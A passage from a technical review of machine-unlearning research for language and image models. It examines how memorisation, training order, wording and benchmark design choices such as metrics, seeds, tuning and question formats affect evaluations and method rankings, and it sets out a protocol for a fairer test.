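| Passages from unpopular books | 0.545 | 0.620 | 0.813 | 0.996 | 1.000 |
| Biographies | 0.571 | 0.686 | 0.897 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
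| Exam questions | 0.580 | 0.731 | 0.943 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The four attacks did little better than guessing on text that the model had seen once, but were almost always right on text it had seen 64 times. They each apply the same rule to every text, so a per-example attack like U-LiRA might detect more, but it would require training many such models.

Memorisation depends on the total amount of training text and when the copies appear, as well as on the number of copies. With the same number of copies, the model trained on 500 billion tokens memorised less than the one trained on 100 billion. When the planted text appeared only in the first quarter of training, smaller Hubble models no longer retained it at the end, and text confined to the last quarter was easier to extract from them than text spread throughout. More pre-training on new text can therefore leave less to unlearn, whereas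 more epochs on the same images usually leave more to unlearn in an image classifier.

These results are a problem for TOFU's original purpose. Maini and colleagues wanted to imitate a private person who appears in a single Wikipedia article. A TOFU model sees 20 question-answer pairs about each author, five times each, at the end of its training, and then reproduces the answers almost perfectly. A large pre-trained model might barely remember an article it had read once, so leaving that model unchanged could be close to the right result. A TOFU author is more like someone whose biography has been copied across many websites.

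### Is pre-trained knowledge harder to remove?

In *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?*, Chew, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared pre-trained and fine-tuned knowledge in models that handle both images and text. They paired real faces with invented people, and real landmarks with invented ones, then fine-tuned the models on the invented half of each pair. They then applied negative preference optimisation (NPO), a version of gradient ascent that makes smaller updates as an answer becomes less likely. In both models they tested, performance on the invented subjects collapsed within the first epoch, while performance on the real ones fell much more slowly.

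They also offer a proof. Let $\theta_0$ be the model before unlearning and $\gamma$ the required drop in its score on the target knowledge. If the model learned that knowledge in pre-training, then under the proof's assumptions its score $s$ on other knowledge must fall by at least

$$s(\theta_0) - s(\theta_u) \;\ge\; \frac{\mu\gamma^2}{2K^2} - \frac{\varepsilon_0\gamma}{K},$$

where $K$, $\mu$ and $\varepsilon_0$ are positive constants. The bound is above zero only when $\gamma$ exceeds $2K\varepsilon_0/\mu$, which the assumptions have to ensure. For fine-tuned knowledge the cost can be zero, because the developer can go back to the weights from before the fine-tuning.

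This contrast is less relevant to TOFU than it looks, because restoring the old weights would erase all 200 authors, including those the model is supposed to keep. The proof also doesn't explain why NPO, which doesn't restore the old weights, removed the invented subjects so quickly.

A simpler explanation is that the models had seen the real faces and landmarks far more often. *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally* (Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach, 2025) tested the effect of frequency by training small language models, with 20 to 210 million weights, from scratch on 10,000 invented biographies. One group of people appeared ten times as often as the rest. The paper then applied gradient ascent to questions about a frequent or an infrequent group.

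In the smallest model, the score on those questions fell below 20% for both groups. But the model could still complete biographies of the people it was meant to forget, and its biography score was about 20 points higher for the frequent group. Larger models retained even more of the biographical knowledge after they stopped answering the questions correctly. Training a model to reply "I don't know" left its biography score at 98% or more, so it had learned to withhold the answers without losing the facts.

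Krishnan and colleagues found the same pattern for real facts in OLMo-7B, a model with public pre-training data. They counted how often pairs such as a country and its capital appeared close together in the data, then unlearned either 100 frequent or 100 infrequent facts. The infrequent facts disappeared faster and more completely. Frequent facts may also be harder to remove for other reasons, such as their links to more of what the model has learned. But in the small models, the two groups of facts differed only in frequency, so frequency itself matters.

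Some of the difference that Chew and colleagues found may therefore come from how often the model saw each fact, and not from pre-training itself. TOFU cannot detect this effect, because the model sees every question-answer pair equally often.

### Wording and surroundings

TOFU presents each fact in one wording and mostly on its own. In *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*, Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2026) tested whether this affects unlearning. They fine-tuned language models with 2 to 7 billion weights on the same invented facts, written in different ways, and then unlearned some of the facts with gradient ascent or task vectors. The task-vector method trains a copy of the model to overfit the facts to be forgotten, then subtracts the resulting change in weights from the original model's weights.

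For each version, they increased the strength of unlearning step by step and recorded how much was left of the knowledge they wanted to remove and the knowledge they wanted to keep. They summarised the trade-off in a score that is 0.5 when a model loses both at the same rate and higher when it loses the target knowledge faster.

| How the training text presented the facts | Effect on unlearning |
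|---|---|
| Three wordings of each fact to forget, one of each fact to keep | Harder than with one wording of everything |
| One wording of each fact to forget, three of each fact to keep | Easier than with one wording of everything |
| Three wordings of every fact | Easier than with one wording of everything |
| Facts to forget and facts to keep mixed in the same passage | Much harder than with separate facts |
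| Mixed in the same passage, but with one sentence per fact | Easier than with facts mixed within sentences |
| Whole passages to forget | Easier than forgetting single facts from passages |

Mixing facts within passages had the most striking effect. Scores were generally around or above 0.6 when the facts appeared separately in three wordings, but nearly all dropped to about 0.5 when the same facts shared passages, which means unlearning was no longer selective.

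Web pages usually contain several facts, and popular facts appear in many wordings. Based on these results, varied wording throughout the training data should make pre-trained knowledge easier to unlearn than TOFU suggests, while passages that mix several facts should make it harder. Mixing facts had the larger effect in the experiments. But three wordings also gave the model three texts to learn from instead of one, so the study does not separate the effect of variety from that of repetition. Wu and colleagues tested only fine-tuned models and left pre-training to future work.

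Baluta, Lamblin and colleagues (2024) found in *Unlearning in- vs. out-of-distribution data in LLMs under gradient-based methods* that it also matters how much a text resembles the rest of the training data. They trained a translation model with 220 million weights for 45,000 steps, about 1.25 passes through its 4.6 million sentence pairs. They mixed sets of 512 ordinary sentence pairs and sets of 512 random ten-character strings into the training data, repeating each set 1, 10 or 100 times. For comparison, they trained a second model without these additions.

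Gradient ascent on the random strings barely affected translation quality, but one pass was too short to remove them fully. The same amount of unlearning on the ordinary sentences reduced exposure (the memorisation measure used earlier for planted telephone numbers) to its minimum, but translation quality fell quickly. Before unlearning, the ordinary sentences had higher exposure the more often the model had seen them. Unlearning sentences that the model had seen 100 times also weakened its memory of similar sentences that it had seen once.

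Even where average exposure had fallen, the model did not behave like the one trained without the sentences. Its probabilities for individual sentences were distributed quite differently, though stopping the ascent earlier reduced the difference. Invented facts about authors are less odd than random strings, but their uniform format still distinguishes them from the pre-training text. That may help explain why unlearning in TOFU damages general knowledge so little.

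### The order of training

Developers usually fine-tune a language model in several stages after pre-training. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* examines what happens when the order of these stages changes. The experimenters fine-tuned five base models on four datasets, one per stage: following instructions, TOFU's fictitious authors, school mathematics and refusing unsafe requests. The refusal stage came first, second, third or last, while the other three stayed in the same order. The experimenters then used gradient ascent, NPO or SimNPO, a simpler version of NPO, to make the models unlearn the refusals.

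The table shows how much the average log-probability of refusal phrases fell after one epoch of gradient ascent. A larger number means faster forgetting, and a negative one means refusals became more likely.

| Position of the refusal stage | Llama, 1 billion weights | Llama, 8 billion weights | Qwen, 14 billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 7.9 | 14.9 | 0.1 |
| Second | 5.3 | 7.2 | 1.4 |
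| Third | 6.3 | 8.2 | 2.7 |
| Last | 0.2 | 2.9 | −0.9 |

Unlearning was usually slowest when it came straight after the training stage to be forgotten. The paper calls this the *recency effect*, and it appeared in 13 of the 15 combinations of model and method. The models that forgot slowly often kept more of their other abilities, so unlearning may have changed them less overall.

The training order also affected how deeply a model forgot. In a separate experiment, a Llama model with 3 billion weights learned two phrasings of the same unsafe answers and a refusal, in six orders. In two of the orders, gradient ascent on one phrasing also suppressed the other, but in the remaining four the other phrasing stayed likely.

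The paper's theoretical argument uses a linear model with more weights than it needs. The model trains on datasets A and B, in either order, and ends with different weights in each case. Gradient ascent on $k$ examples with inputs $X$ and targets $y$ then repeats the step

$$\theta_t = \theta_{t-1} + \frac{2\eta}{k}X^\top(X\theta_{t-1} - y).$$

Subtracting this equation for one order from the same equation for the other cancels $y$. The difference $\Delta_t$ between the two sets of weights therefore follows

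$$\Delta_t = \Big(I + \frac{2\eta}{k}X^\top X\Big)\Delta_{t-1}.$$

The matrix in brackets stretches any part of the difference that affects predictions on the forget set. With a single forget example of length 1 and $\eta = 0.05$, that part grows by 10% per step and reaches 117 times its original size after 50 steps. Two models that started close together will eventually be too far apart to both match the same retrained model.

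The theorem covers only methods that use gradients from the forget set alone, which excludes several in TOFU that also train on retained data. It also assumes that both training orders share one retrained model. If the retrained model has to follow the original model's training order, there is a different one for each order, and the theorem doesn't rule out that each unlearned model could match its own. The experiments don't test this, because they compare the unlearned models only with one another.

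In TOFU, unlearning starts right after the model has learned about the invented authors. The recency effect suggests that this is when unlearning is hardest, so TOFU may make it look harder than it would be for knowledge from pre-training, which is usually followed by several later training stages. Chew and colleagues found the opposite, since the recently taught subjects were forgotten first. But their real and invented subjects probably also differed in frequency, wording and context, while the recency experiments kept one dataset's content fixed and changed its place in training. Settling the question would require teaching the same facts to otherwise identical models, in pre-training for some and in fine-tuning for others.

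### Requests that don't match what the model knows

Researchers who test unlearning with TOFU know exactly which facts the model has learned, because they fine-tuned it on those facts, whereas a person who asks a company to delete their data doesn't know what its model has learned about them. The Hubble experiments suggest that even a single training document is a poor guide to what a model has learned from it, because the models memorised some details from a biography, such as an email address or occupation, differently from others.

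Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Confess What You Know*, reproduced this problem with 20 of TOFU's invented authors. For each author, they split 15 of the question-answer pairs into three groups of five and trained the model on only two of the groups. The deletion request then covered one of those two groups, either alone or together with the third group. The table gives the average probability of the correct answers before unlearning and after 48 steps of gradient ascent.

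| | Learned and requested | Learned but not requested | Facts about other authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.995 | 0.996 | 0.995 |
| Request covers learned facts only | 0.327 | 0.637 | 0.669 |
| Request also covers facts never learned | 0.350 | 0.403 | 0.435 |

When an unlearning request left out some of what the model had learned about an author, the model's recall of those facts dropped hardly more than its recall of facts about unrelated authors. The drop reflected general damage to the model, so a person who forgot to include an old address in a request could not rely on unlearning to remove it with the rest.

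Adding facts the model had never learned made the damage much worse. The model forgot the requested facts about as much as before, but the probability of correct answers about other authors fell to 0.435 instead of 0.669. Kim, Lee and colleagues trace this to the direction of the gradients. The gradients for facts the model had never seen overlapped far more with those of the retained data than the gradients for memorised facts did.

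The size of the gradients probably contributes too. As in a fully fitted image classifier, memorised answers have tiny gradients and unfamiliar ones have large ones. If a request mixes the two, much of the gradient ascent update will come from facts the model never learned.

Kim, Lee and colleagues build a forget set by questioning the model about the person, asking follow-up questions, and keeping only the claims it repeats consistently. The method doesn't need the training data, and in their tests it preserved the model's other abilities better than other ways of building a forget set without that data. The forget set also includes false claims about the person that the model repeats consistently. Whoever made the request may want these removed too, but removing them doesn't correspond to deleting a training example.

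### Unlearning text planted in pre-training

Hubble allows a more realistic test, because its planted texts were part of pre-training and the number of copies is known. Wei and colleagues took book passages and biographies that appeared 256 times in the largest model's training data. They used half of them as the forget set and checked whether the model still retained the other half. They also had a model trained on the same data without any planted text, which shows the behavior of a model that was never trained on the forget set.

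They tried three unlearning methods and searched over the settings of each. Two of them, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU) and Representation Rerouting, disrupt the model's internal activations on the forget set. The third, SatImp, adjusts how strongly unlearning acts on different parts of the text. None reached the goal of forgetting one half and keeping the other, though SatImp came closest. All three also weakened the model's memory of the texts it was supposed to keep and its performance on unseen texts of the same kind. Using the texts to be kept as the retain set, instead of general Wikipedia text, did not change the overall pattern.

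This is good evidence that the difficulty of selective unlearning is not just a product of fine-tuning. But text repeated 256 times in the training data is an extreme case, and the test is weak evidence about text that appears once or four times. Wei and colleagues ran their unlearning test only on the 8-billion-weight model trained on 500 billion tokens. Hubble also includes models trained on fewer tokens and models with the planted text inserted in different quarters of training. Running the same methods on them would show whether longer pre-training makes a model easier to damage, and whether the recency effect holds in pre-training.

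### The case for fine-tuned benchmarks

Maini and colleagues call the restriction to fine-tuning a limitation "by design". It lets them control what the model has seen without searching a vast pre-training dataset, and it makes it practical to retrain a reference model. They ran their experiments on two graphics cards. Hubble took about 200,000 hours of computing on much more powerful cards, or roughly 130 days on its cluster of 64.

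Benchmarks that target existing pre-trained knowledge avoid this drawback but generally have no retrained model to compare against. *PreUnlearn* (2026) sorts benchmarks by where the knowledge came from, and Yoon and colleagues examine which ones compare the unlearned model with a retrained one. The table combines the two and adds Hubble.

| Benchmark | What the model should forget | Where the model learned it | Comparison with a model that never saw the data |
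|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU | Invented authors | Fine-tuning | Yes |
| MUSE | News articles and fan fiction | Fine-tuning | For privacy leakage, but not for memorised text or facts |
| RWKU | Real-world knowledge | Pre-training | No |
| WMDP | Hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and computer security | Pre-training | No |
| Hubble | Planted passages and biographies | Pre-training | Yes, with a model that saw none of the planted text |

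Without a reference model that never learned the facts, a tester can tell that a model has stopped answering but not whether it behaves as if it had never learned them. The tester may also be unsure whether the facts were in the training data. *PULSE* (2025), a benchmark that tests fine-tuned and pre-trained knowledge separately, uses celebrities whom the model already recognises well. They very likely appear in the pre-training data, but the benchmark can't confirm it.

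TOFU also does not fully control what the model knows. According to *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025), fine-tuning on the retained authors alone can teach a model something about the forgotten ones, because the two groups share patterns. The retrained model learns the same patterns, so comparing the unlearned model with it accounts for this. The problem is more serious for tests that fine-tune an unlearned model again to see whether the forgotten facts return. If they do, the model may have recovered them from its weights or inferred them from the retained authors. Yoon and colleagues also point out that several later papers ran TOFU without a reference model, so they lose the benefit of that comparison.

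Fine-tuning also leads to real deletion requests. Wu and colleagues note that private data often enters a model when a company adapts it to a particular task. For example, a hospital that fine-tunes a model on patient records knows which records it used and can feasibly retrain a reference model from the same pre-trained model. TOFU resembles this case, although real records would mix many facts in each document and describe some patients far more often than others.

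## Which benchmark choices change the ranking of methods?

A method that ranks first on one dataset can be unusable on another. The random-sample tests of Li and colleagues are an example. Suppose a tester discards every method whose test accuracy differs from the retrained model's by more than five points, then ranks the rest by the forget-accuracy gap.

| Rank | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | TinyImageNet, MobileViT |
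|---|---|---|
| 1 | PGU (+4.6) | Bad Teacher (+34.2) |
| 2 | NIU (+7.5) | Sparse fine-tuning (+37.8) |
| 3 | SalUn (+8.5) | Selective Synaptic Dampening (+40.0) |
| 4 | Bad Teacher (+8.6) | FCS (+41.6) |
| Last | Six methods tied (+9.9) | SalUn (−47.6) |

PGU changes the weights only in directions that matter little for the retained images. It leads on CIFAR-10, but on TinyImageNet it cuts test accuracy to 8.1%, against 58.5% for the retrained model. NIU repeatedly adds noise to the network and repairs the damage by fine-tuning. It also falls in the ranking on TinyImageNet, where its test accuracy is eight points below the retrained model's.

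SalUn falls to last place on TinyImageNet because it forgot too much. Its forget accuracy was 98.6% on CIFAR-10 but only 8.0% on TinyImageNet, 47.6 points below the retrained model's 55.6%. The do-nothing baseline was closer, at 44.4 points above the retrained model.

The two tests differed in their images, their architecture and their number of classes (10 and 50). The forget sets had 1,000 and 500 images, 2% of the training data in both cases. The settings, mostly published ones, may also suit one network better than the other. The example therefore shows that a ranking may change on a new test, but not which difference caused the change.

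### The measure and the cut-off

The ranking can also change when the same runs are scored with a different metric. One membership inference attack in *MUBox* uses the entropy of the model's output, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many classes. The table compares this attack with forget accuracy for the four leading methods on CIFAR-10.

| Model | Forget-accuracy gap | Forget set labelled "unseen" |
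|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 0 | 23.5% |
| PGU | +4.6 | 7.1% |
| NIU | +7.5 | 15.8% |
| SalUn | +8.5 | 17.7% |
| Bad Teacher | +8.6 | 22.7% |

Ranking these four methods by how close their attack results are to the retrained model's puts them in exactly the opposite order. This is probably because Bad Teacher trains the model to imitate an untrained network on the forget set. That makes the model less certain about the forgotten images, often without changing its top answer.

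A third measure in *MUBox* is the distance between the weights of the unlearned and retrained models. The Second-order update would tie for first on this measure, although it left the network almost unchanged.

The five-point limit on lost accuracy also affects the ranking. With a ten-point limit, Masked Small Gradients (MSG) would rank first on CIFAR-10. MSG resets the weights with the smallest gradients and then retrains the network on the retain set. Its gap was only −2.2, but its test accuracy was almost nine points below the retrained model's. On TinyImageNet, the same limit would readmit NIU, which would rank first with a gap of +22.0.

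### The task

PGU had the smallest gap on CIFAR-10 when forgetting random images, but its gap was +85.1 when forgetting a whole class. Selective Synaptic Dampening removed the class completely and matched the retrained model's test accuracy to within half a point, but it cut test accuracy to 50% when forgetting random images.

The difficulty of the forget set also changes the ranking. When Li and colleagues used the 1,000 images with the highest loss as the forget set, SalUn came first with a gap of +8.6 and PGU came only fifth with +25.8.

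### Training seeds

Many researchers train one original model and run an unlearning method on it several times with different *seeds*, the numbers that fix the random choices in a run. *On the Limitation of Evaluating Machine Unlearning* (Lanyon, Finke and colleagues, 2025) compares this practice with training eleven original models from different seeds and running the method once on each. The experiments used a ResNet-18 and class-forgetting tasks based on CIFAR-100.

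Let $Z$ be a method's score and $S$ the seed used to train the original model. The total variance of the score has two parts:

$$\operatorname{Var}(Z) = \operatorname{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[Z \mid S]\big) + \mathbb{E}\big[\operatorname{Var}(Z \mid S)\big].$$

The variation in an unlearning method's scores is the sum of the variation between original models and the average variation between unlearning runs on the same model. Repeated runs on a single original model measure only the second part. For Selective Synaptic Dampening, that part is zero because the method involves no randomness. Eleven runs on one original model therefore give eleven identical scores, which makes the method look perfectly reliable. But Lanyon and colleagues found that its scores varied widely from one original model to another.

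Testing on only one original model could easily change a ranking. Suppose, with invented figures, that a deterministic method leaves 0% forget accuracy on half of all original models and 40% on the other half, while a rival always leaves 15%. If the target is 0%, a tester with one original model is equally likely to prefer either method, and repeating the runs on that model won't reveal the problem because the scores won't change. Lanyon and colleagues measured only the spread of scores, not how often rankings change in practice, and they compared just one set of eleven runs of each kind.

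In the *MUBox* example, the difference between SalUn and Bad Teacher on CIFAR-10 is one image out of 1,000. A new seed could easily reverse their order.

Cadet and colleagues reduced this problem by using ten original models for each of nine combinations of dataset and architecture. They counted a method as failed on a combination unless it produced a usable model from each of the ten. The Fisher method failed on all nine combinations, an influence-function update on six and SCRUB on one. A test with a single original model can miss failures that occur only with some seeds.

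### Tuning

Some benchmarks give every method the same training settings, which can determine which method ranks first, even though it seems fair. Chew and colleagues show this with GEMMU, their benchmark for models that handle both images and text. It covers 139 real people, landmarks, car brands and fruits that the models learned about in pre-training. The score is the model's average performance on knowledge it should keep minus average performance on knowledge it should forget.

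The ranking of RMU and KL Min reversed when the learning rate (step size) changed. RMU disrupts the model's internal activations, while KL Min applies gradient ascent to the forget set and keeps the model's other outputs close to the original's. At a learning rate of 0.00001, RMU clearly won and KL Min had almost no effect. At 0.00005, KL Min won by a wide margin.

Chew and colleagues then searched for the best settings for each of nine methods. The ranking still differed between the two models they tested. KL Min ranked third on LLaVA-1.5-7B and seventh on Qwen3-VL-8B, while SCRUB ranked fourth on LLaVA and first on Qwen. Gradient difference, which combines ascent on the forget set with descent on the retain set, ranked first on LLaVA and second on Qwen. MANU, a newer method that had beaten gradient difference on an earlier benchmark, ranked sixth on LLaVA and fifth on Qwen.

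Tuning may also explain a large disagreement between two image benchmarks. Cadet and colleagues tried 300 combinations of settings for each of 18 methods, and MSG and Convolution Transpose (CT) were among the best. In *MUBox*, which mostly used published settings, MSG had a test accuracy of 84.2% on CIFAR-10 and CT had 65.6%, compared with 92.9% for the retrained model.

CT transposes the network's convolution filters, which scrambles much of what the network has learned. It then has to retrain the network on the retain set for long enough to repair the damage. On CIFAR-10, CT took 2.2% of the full retraining time in *MUBox* but about 5.7% in tests by Cadet and colleagues. For MSG, the shares were 2.4% and about 15%. The length of full retraining probably differed between the studies, but these figures suggest that *MUBox* stopped both methods too early.

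Cadet and colleagues tuned each method extensively, choosing settings that brought its accuracies close to those of a retrained model. A developer who had such a model would not need to unlearn anything, so the ranking shows what the methods can achieve under ideal tuning. In practice, a method that is easy to tune without a retrained model might do better.

### Combining several scores

Most benchmarks measure several things and then combine them, and the formula can matter more than the measurements. Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025), in *OpenUnlearning*, tested eight methods on TOFU, the benchmark of invented authors. They used a Llama model with 1 billion weights, tried 27 combinations of settings per method and gave each method three scores between 0 and 1:

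- *Memorisation* is higher when the model has less knowledge of the forgotten facts.
- *Privacy* is higher when membership attacks give results similar to those for the retrained model.
- *Utility* measures performance on other questions and whether answers about the forgotten authors are fluent.

They combined the scores with the harmonic mean, which for three scores is

$$H = \frac{3}{1/m + 1/p + 1/u}.$$

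A single score near zero pulls $H$ towards zero, however good the others are. The table also gives the harmonic mean without privacy and the ordinary average, calculated here, of all three scores.

| Model or method | Memorisation | Privacy | Utility | Harmonic mean | Harmonic mean without privacy | Ordinary average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.47 | 0.77 |
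| SimNPO | 0.32 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| RMU | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| UNDIAL | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.78 | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| AltPO | 0.63 | 0.06 | 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.76 | 0.55 |
| IdkNLL | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.93 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.39 |
| NPO | 0.52 | 0.06 | 0.99 | 0.15 | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| IdkDPO | 0.56 | 0.06 | 0.95 | 0.14 | 0.71 | 0.52 |
| Gradient difference | 0.97 | 0.003 | 0.79 | 0.009 | 0.87 | 0.59 |

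Gradient difference ranks last by the harmonic mean, but first if privacy is left out and second if the ordinary average is used instead. SimNPO falls from first to sixth when privacy is left out.

A reasonable formula should rank the retrained model first, since that is the model the methods are trying to match. Without the privacy score, the retrained model's harmonic mean is 0.47 (the paper's table repeats 0.58, the mean of all three scores), and six of the eight methods beat it. This happens because the memorisation score keeps rising when a method pushes the model's knowledge below what a retrained model would have. Of the three scores, only privacy penalises this.

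The low privacy scores may also reflect how Dorna and colleagues chose the settings. They tuned each method on memorisation and utility alone, because a developer would not have the retrained model that the privacy score requires. This favours settings that forget too much, which then lower the method's final score. They acknowledge that how the settings are chosen can change the ranking substantially.

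Like the score without privacy, GEMMU's score doesn't compare the unlearned model with a retrained one, so more forgetting always improves the score. Gradient difference ranked first on GEMMU for LLaVA, with 0% accuracy on text-only multiple-choice questions about the forgotten subjects. A model that had never learned about those subjects would get some right by guessing.

Cadet and colleagues ranked methods in three ways, and the rankings also differ. The first compares the unlearned model's accuracies on the retain, forget and test sets with the retrained model's. The second uses a population attack, which applies one rule to every image. For each of these two, they sorted the methods into good, average and poor groups on each of the nine combinations and counted how often each method was in the good group. The third counts how often a method was on the *Pareto frontier*, meaning that no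 other method beat it on both measures.

The table shows the top seven entries from the 2023 NeurIPS competition. Tied methods share a rank.

| Entry | Place in competition | Rank by accuracy match | Rank by attack | Times on frontier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forget-Contrast-Strengthen (FCS) | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| Masked Small Gradients (MSG) | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Confuse-Finetune-Weaken | 3 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
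| Prune-Reinitialize-Match-Quantize | 4 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Convolution Transpose (CT) | 5 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Knowledge-Distillation-Entropy | 6 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Repeated-Noise-Injection | 7 | 7 | 2 | 0 |

The competition winner did not keep its lead, and Cadet and colleagues conclude that it is less reliable on other datasets and architectures. The second-placed entry, MSG, ranked first on both measures and was nearly always in the good group. But it was never on the frontier, because on every combination of dataset and architecture some other method was at least as good on both measures and better on at least one.

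Counting group memberships also doesn't show how badly a method can fail. On CIFAR-100 with a ResNet-18, MSG had 38% test accuracy, compared with 55% for the retrained model. The summed relative error in MSG's three accuracies was 0.71, only slightly better than the unchanged original model's 0.85. FCS had the lowest error in that test, at 0.04.

### The questions

Testers of language models also choose how to ask about each fact, and this can change the ranking. GEMMU has questions that show a picture of each subject and questions that name it. On the multiple-choice questions given to Qwen, RMU ranks first of the nine methods if only the picture questions count. Accuracy on the forgotten subjects fell from 88.8% to 2.5%, while accuracy on the others stayed at 84.3%. RMU drops to seventh if only the text questions count, because the model still answered 83.9% of the questions about the forgotten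 subjects correctly. RMU stopped the model from connecting a picture of a face or a building with the facts about it, but did not remove those facts.

Most benchmarks also test forgotten and retained facts separately. *LLM Unlearning Benchmarks are Weak Measures of Progress* (Thaker, Hu and colleagues, 2024) combines a TOFU question about a forgotten author and one about a retained author in a single prompt. A retrained model makes up an answer to the first question and answers the second correctly.

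The test covered three methods, using prompts that paired a question about forgotten facts with one about retained facts. The first method trains the model to prefer refusals, and the model often refused to answer either question. The second, ECO, uses a classifier to recognise questions about forgotten facts and then corrupts the model's input. It also tended to treat the whole prompt as forbidden, though in one example the model answered both questions correctly and so revealed the forgotten author. Both methods had done well on retained questions asked alone but did much worse on the pairs. The third method, gradient ascent, started with a lower score that barely fell on the pairs, so most of its disadvantage came from the benchmark asking one question at a time.

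A similar change affected RMU on WMDP, the benchmark of hazardous knowledge. Thaker and colleagues took harmless exam questions and replaced one wrong answer with "SARS-CoV-2", a term common in the text to be forgotten. The RMU model's accuracy on college biology fell by 20 points, compared with 2 points for the original model. A version of RMU with extra training against attacks lost even more and scored below random guessing.

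If testers know the questions in advance, the best-scoring method may involve no unlearning. Thaker and colleagues added a filter to a TOFU model that had undergone no unlearning and still had every fact in its weights. The filter returns a refusal whenever the full name of an author to be forgotten appears in the question or the answer. It blocked at least 99.7% of the questions in the forget set and none in the retain set.

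### What happens after unlearning

Benchmarks usually score a model as soon as unlearning ends. In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) trained ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 for 300 epochs, then used a range of methods to unlearn atypical images, such as 10% of the aeroplane class. Before scoring each unlearned model, they fine-tuned it on the retain set alone, with a small learning rate.

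Several methods had lowered forget accuracy to about 50%, the same as the retrained model's. After the extra fine-tuning, which used none of the forgotten images, their forget accuracy rose to nearly 100%, and their forget-accuracy gap grew from about 0 to almost +50. The retrained model stayed at 50% after the same fine-tuning, so the recovery must have come from traces of the forget set in the unlearned models' weights.

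This test can separate methods that had looked equally good. Methods were easier to reverse when they left the weights close to the original model's. Unlearned and retrained models behaved alike on typical images, so a benchmark that uses only those images would miss the difference.

The test matters in practice because a company may well continue training a model on the data it is allowed to keep. Many unlearning methods also end with fine-tuning on the retain set to recover lost accuracy, so a method's score could depend on how long that fine-tuning lasts.

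Developers often *quantise* language models, which means storing the weights with fewer digits to save memory. This can change a model even without further training. Dorna and colleagues checked whether 12 measures of unlearning gave stable results when they reduced the weights to 4 bits. On a scale from 0 to 1, extraction strength, which measures how easily a model can complete a memorised text, scored 0.95 for stability. Four membership attacks scored between 0.48 and 0.61. The same attacks make up the privacy score that ranks SimNPO first and gradient difference last, so that ranking might change after quantisation. Leaving the attacks out would have a drawback, because three of the four were also among the best measures at distinguishing models that had learned the facts from models that had not.

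### Choices that mainly shift the scores

A stronger membership attack makes most methods look worse but may leave their ranking largely unchanged, as Hayes and colleagues found with their per-example attack, U-LiRA. Cadet and colleagues used the same kind of attack on CIFAR-10 to test the methods that had ranked best across all their datasets and architectures. MSG and CT, which had led under the weaker attack, still did well.

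The size of the forget set also had a limited effect at the top of the ranking. Li and colleagues varied it from 2% to 20% of the CIFAR-10 training data, and PGU stayed closest to the retrained model throughout. Some lower-ranked methods were much more sensitive. For example, L-CODEC, which updates only selected weights, lost much more test accuracy as the forget set grew.

Testing with new questions or images mostly corrects scores inflated by testing on the examples used for unlearning. Chew and colleagues used five examples of each subject for unlearning and ten others for testing. In a representative case, forgetting and retention both seemed better on the examples used for unlearning than on the new ones. A method that overfits more than its rivals would rank lower when tested on new examples, but this gap alone doesn't show that rankings change.

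The evidence that a benchmark choice changes the ranking is strongest where testers scored the same unlearned models twice, using a different attack, formula or type of question the second time, because chance differences between training runs cannot explain the result. The reversal between learning rates in GEMMU is also clear, because it was large and only the learning rate changed. The change in ranking between CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet is weaker evidence, because it rests on single runs that differed in several ways. For seeds, there is evidence so far that scores are unstable, but not that the ranking changes.

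## What would a fair test require?

A fair test varies only how much the original model is trained. The protocol described here uses one dataset, CIFAR-10, and one architecture, ResNet-18. Its steps are given in order, and each prevents a flaw that has weakened earlier tests.

### Training the models

The experimenter starts with an ordinary training recipe, including data augmentation, momentum and a step-size schedule. They also write down a stopping rule in advance, such as 200 epochs or a training loss that stays below 0.001 for 20 epochs, so that they can't later pick the training length that suits a favoured method.

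A fair test requires the training loss, training accuracy, test accuracy and gradient norm (the length of the gradient vector) of each saved network. The original papers on Unrolling, First-order and Second-order leave out most of these figures. The gradient norm should be computed for each image and then averaged, because large gradients can cancel and make the norm of the average gradient small.

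The three lengths of training can come from checkpoints of a single run, saved before the network fits its training data, soon after it does, and long afterwards. This keeps the seed, data and architecture fixed.

The step-size schedule complicates comparisons between checkpoints. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Unlearning Evaluation Through Subset Statistical Independence* that a ResNet-18 had 85.2% test accuracy after 40% of its training and 93.3% after 80%. If the step size shrank in between, that could explain part of the rise. One remedy is to keep the step size constant during the main run, then finish training each checkpoint with the same short step-size decay.

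Retraining once on the retain set with the same recipe, and saving the model at the same three points, gives each checkpoint its own reference, which Liang and Li's study lacked. If the forget set is a whole class, an epoch on the retain set has 10% fewer steps, so the paper should state whether the runs match in epochs or in steps.

### How many training seeds?

The experimenter repeats all of this with ten training seeds. In a larger study than the one described earlier, Lanyon, Finke and colleagues (2025), in *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning*, used 75 original models per task and ran each method ten times on each. With $I$ original models and $J$ runs on each, the variance of a method's average score is

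$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar Z) = \frac{1}{I}\left(\sigma^2_{\text{train}} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{unlearn}}}{J}\right),$$

where $\sigma^2_{\text{train}}$ is the variance between original models and $\sigma^2_{\text{unlearn}}$ the variance between runs on the same one. More runs per model shrink only the second term.

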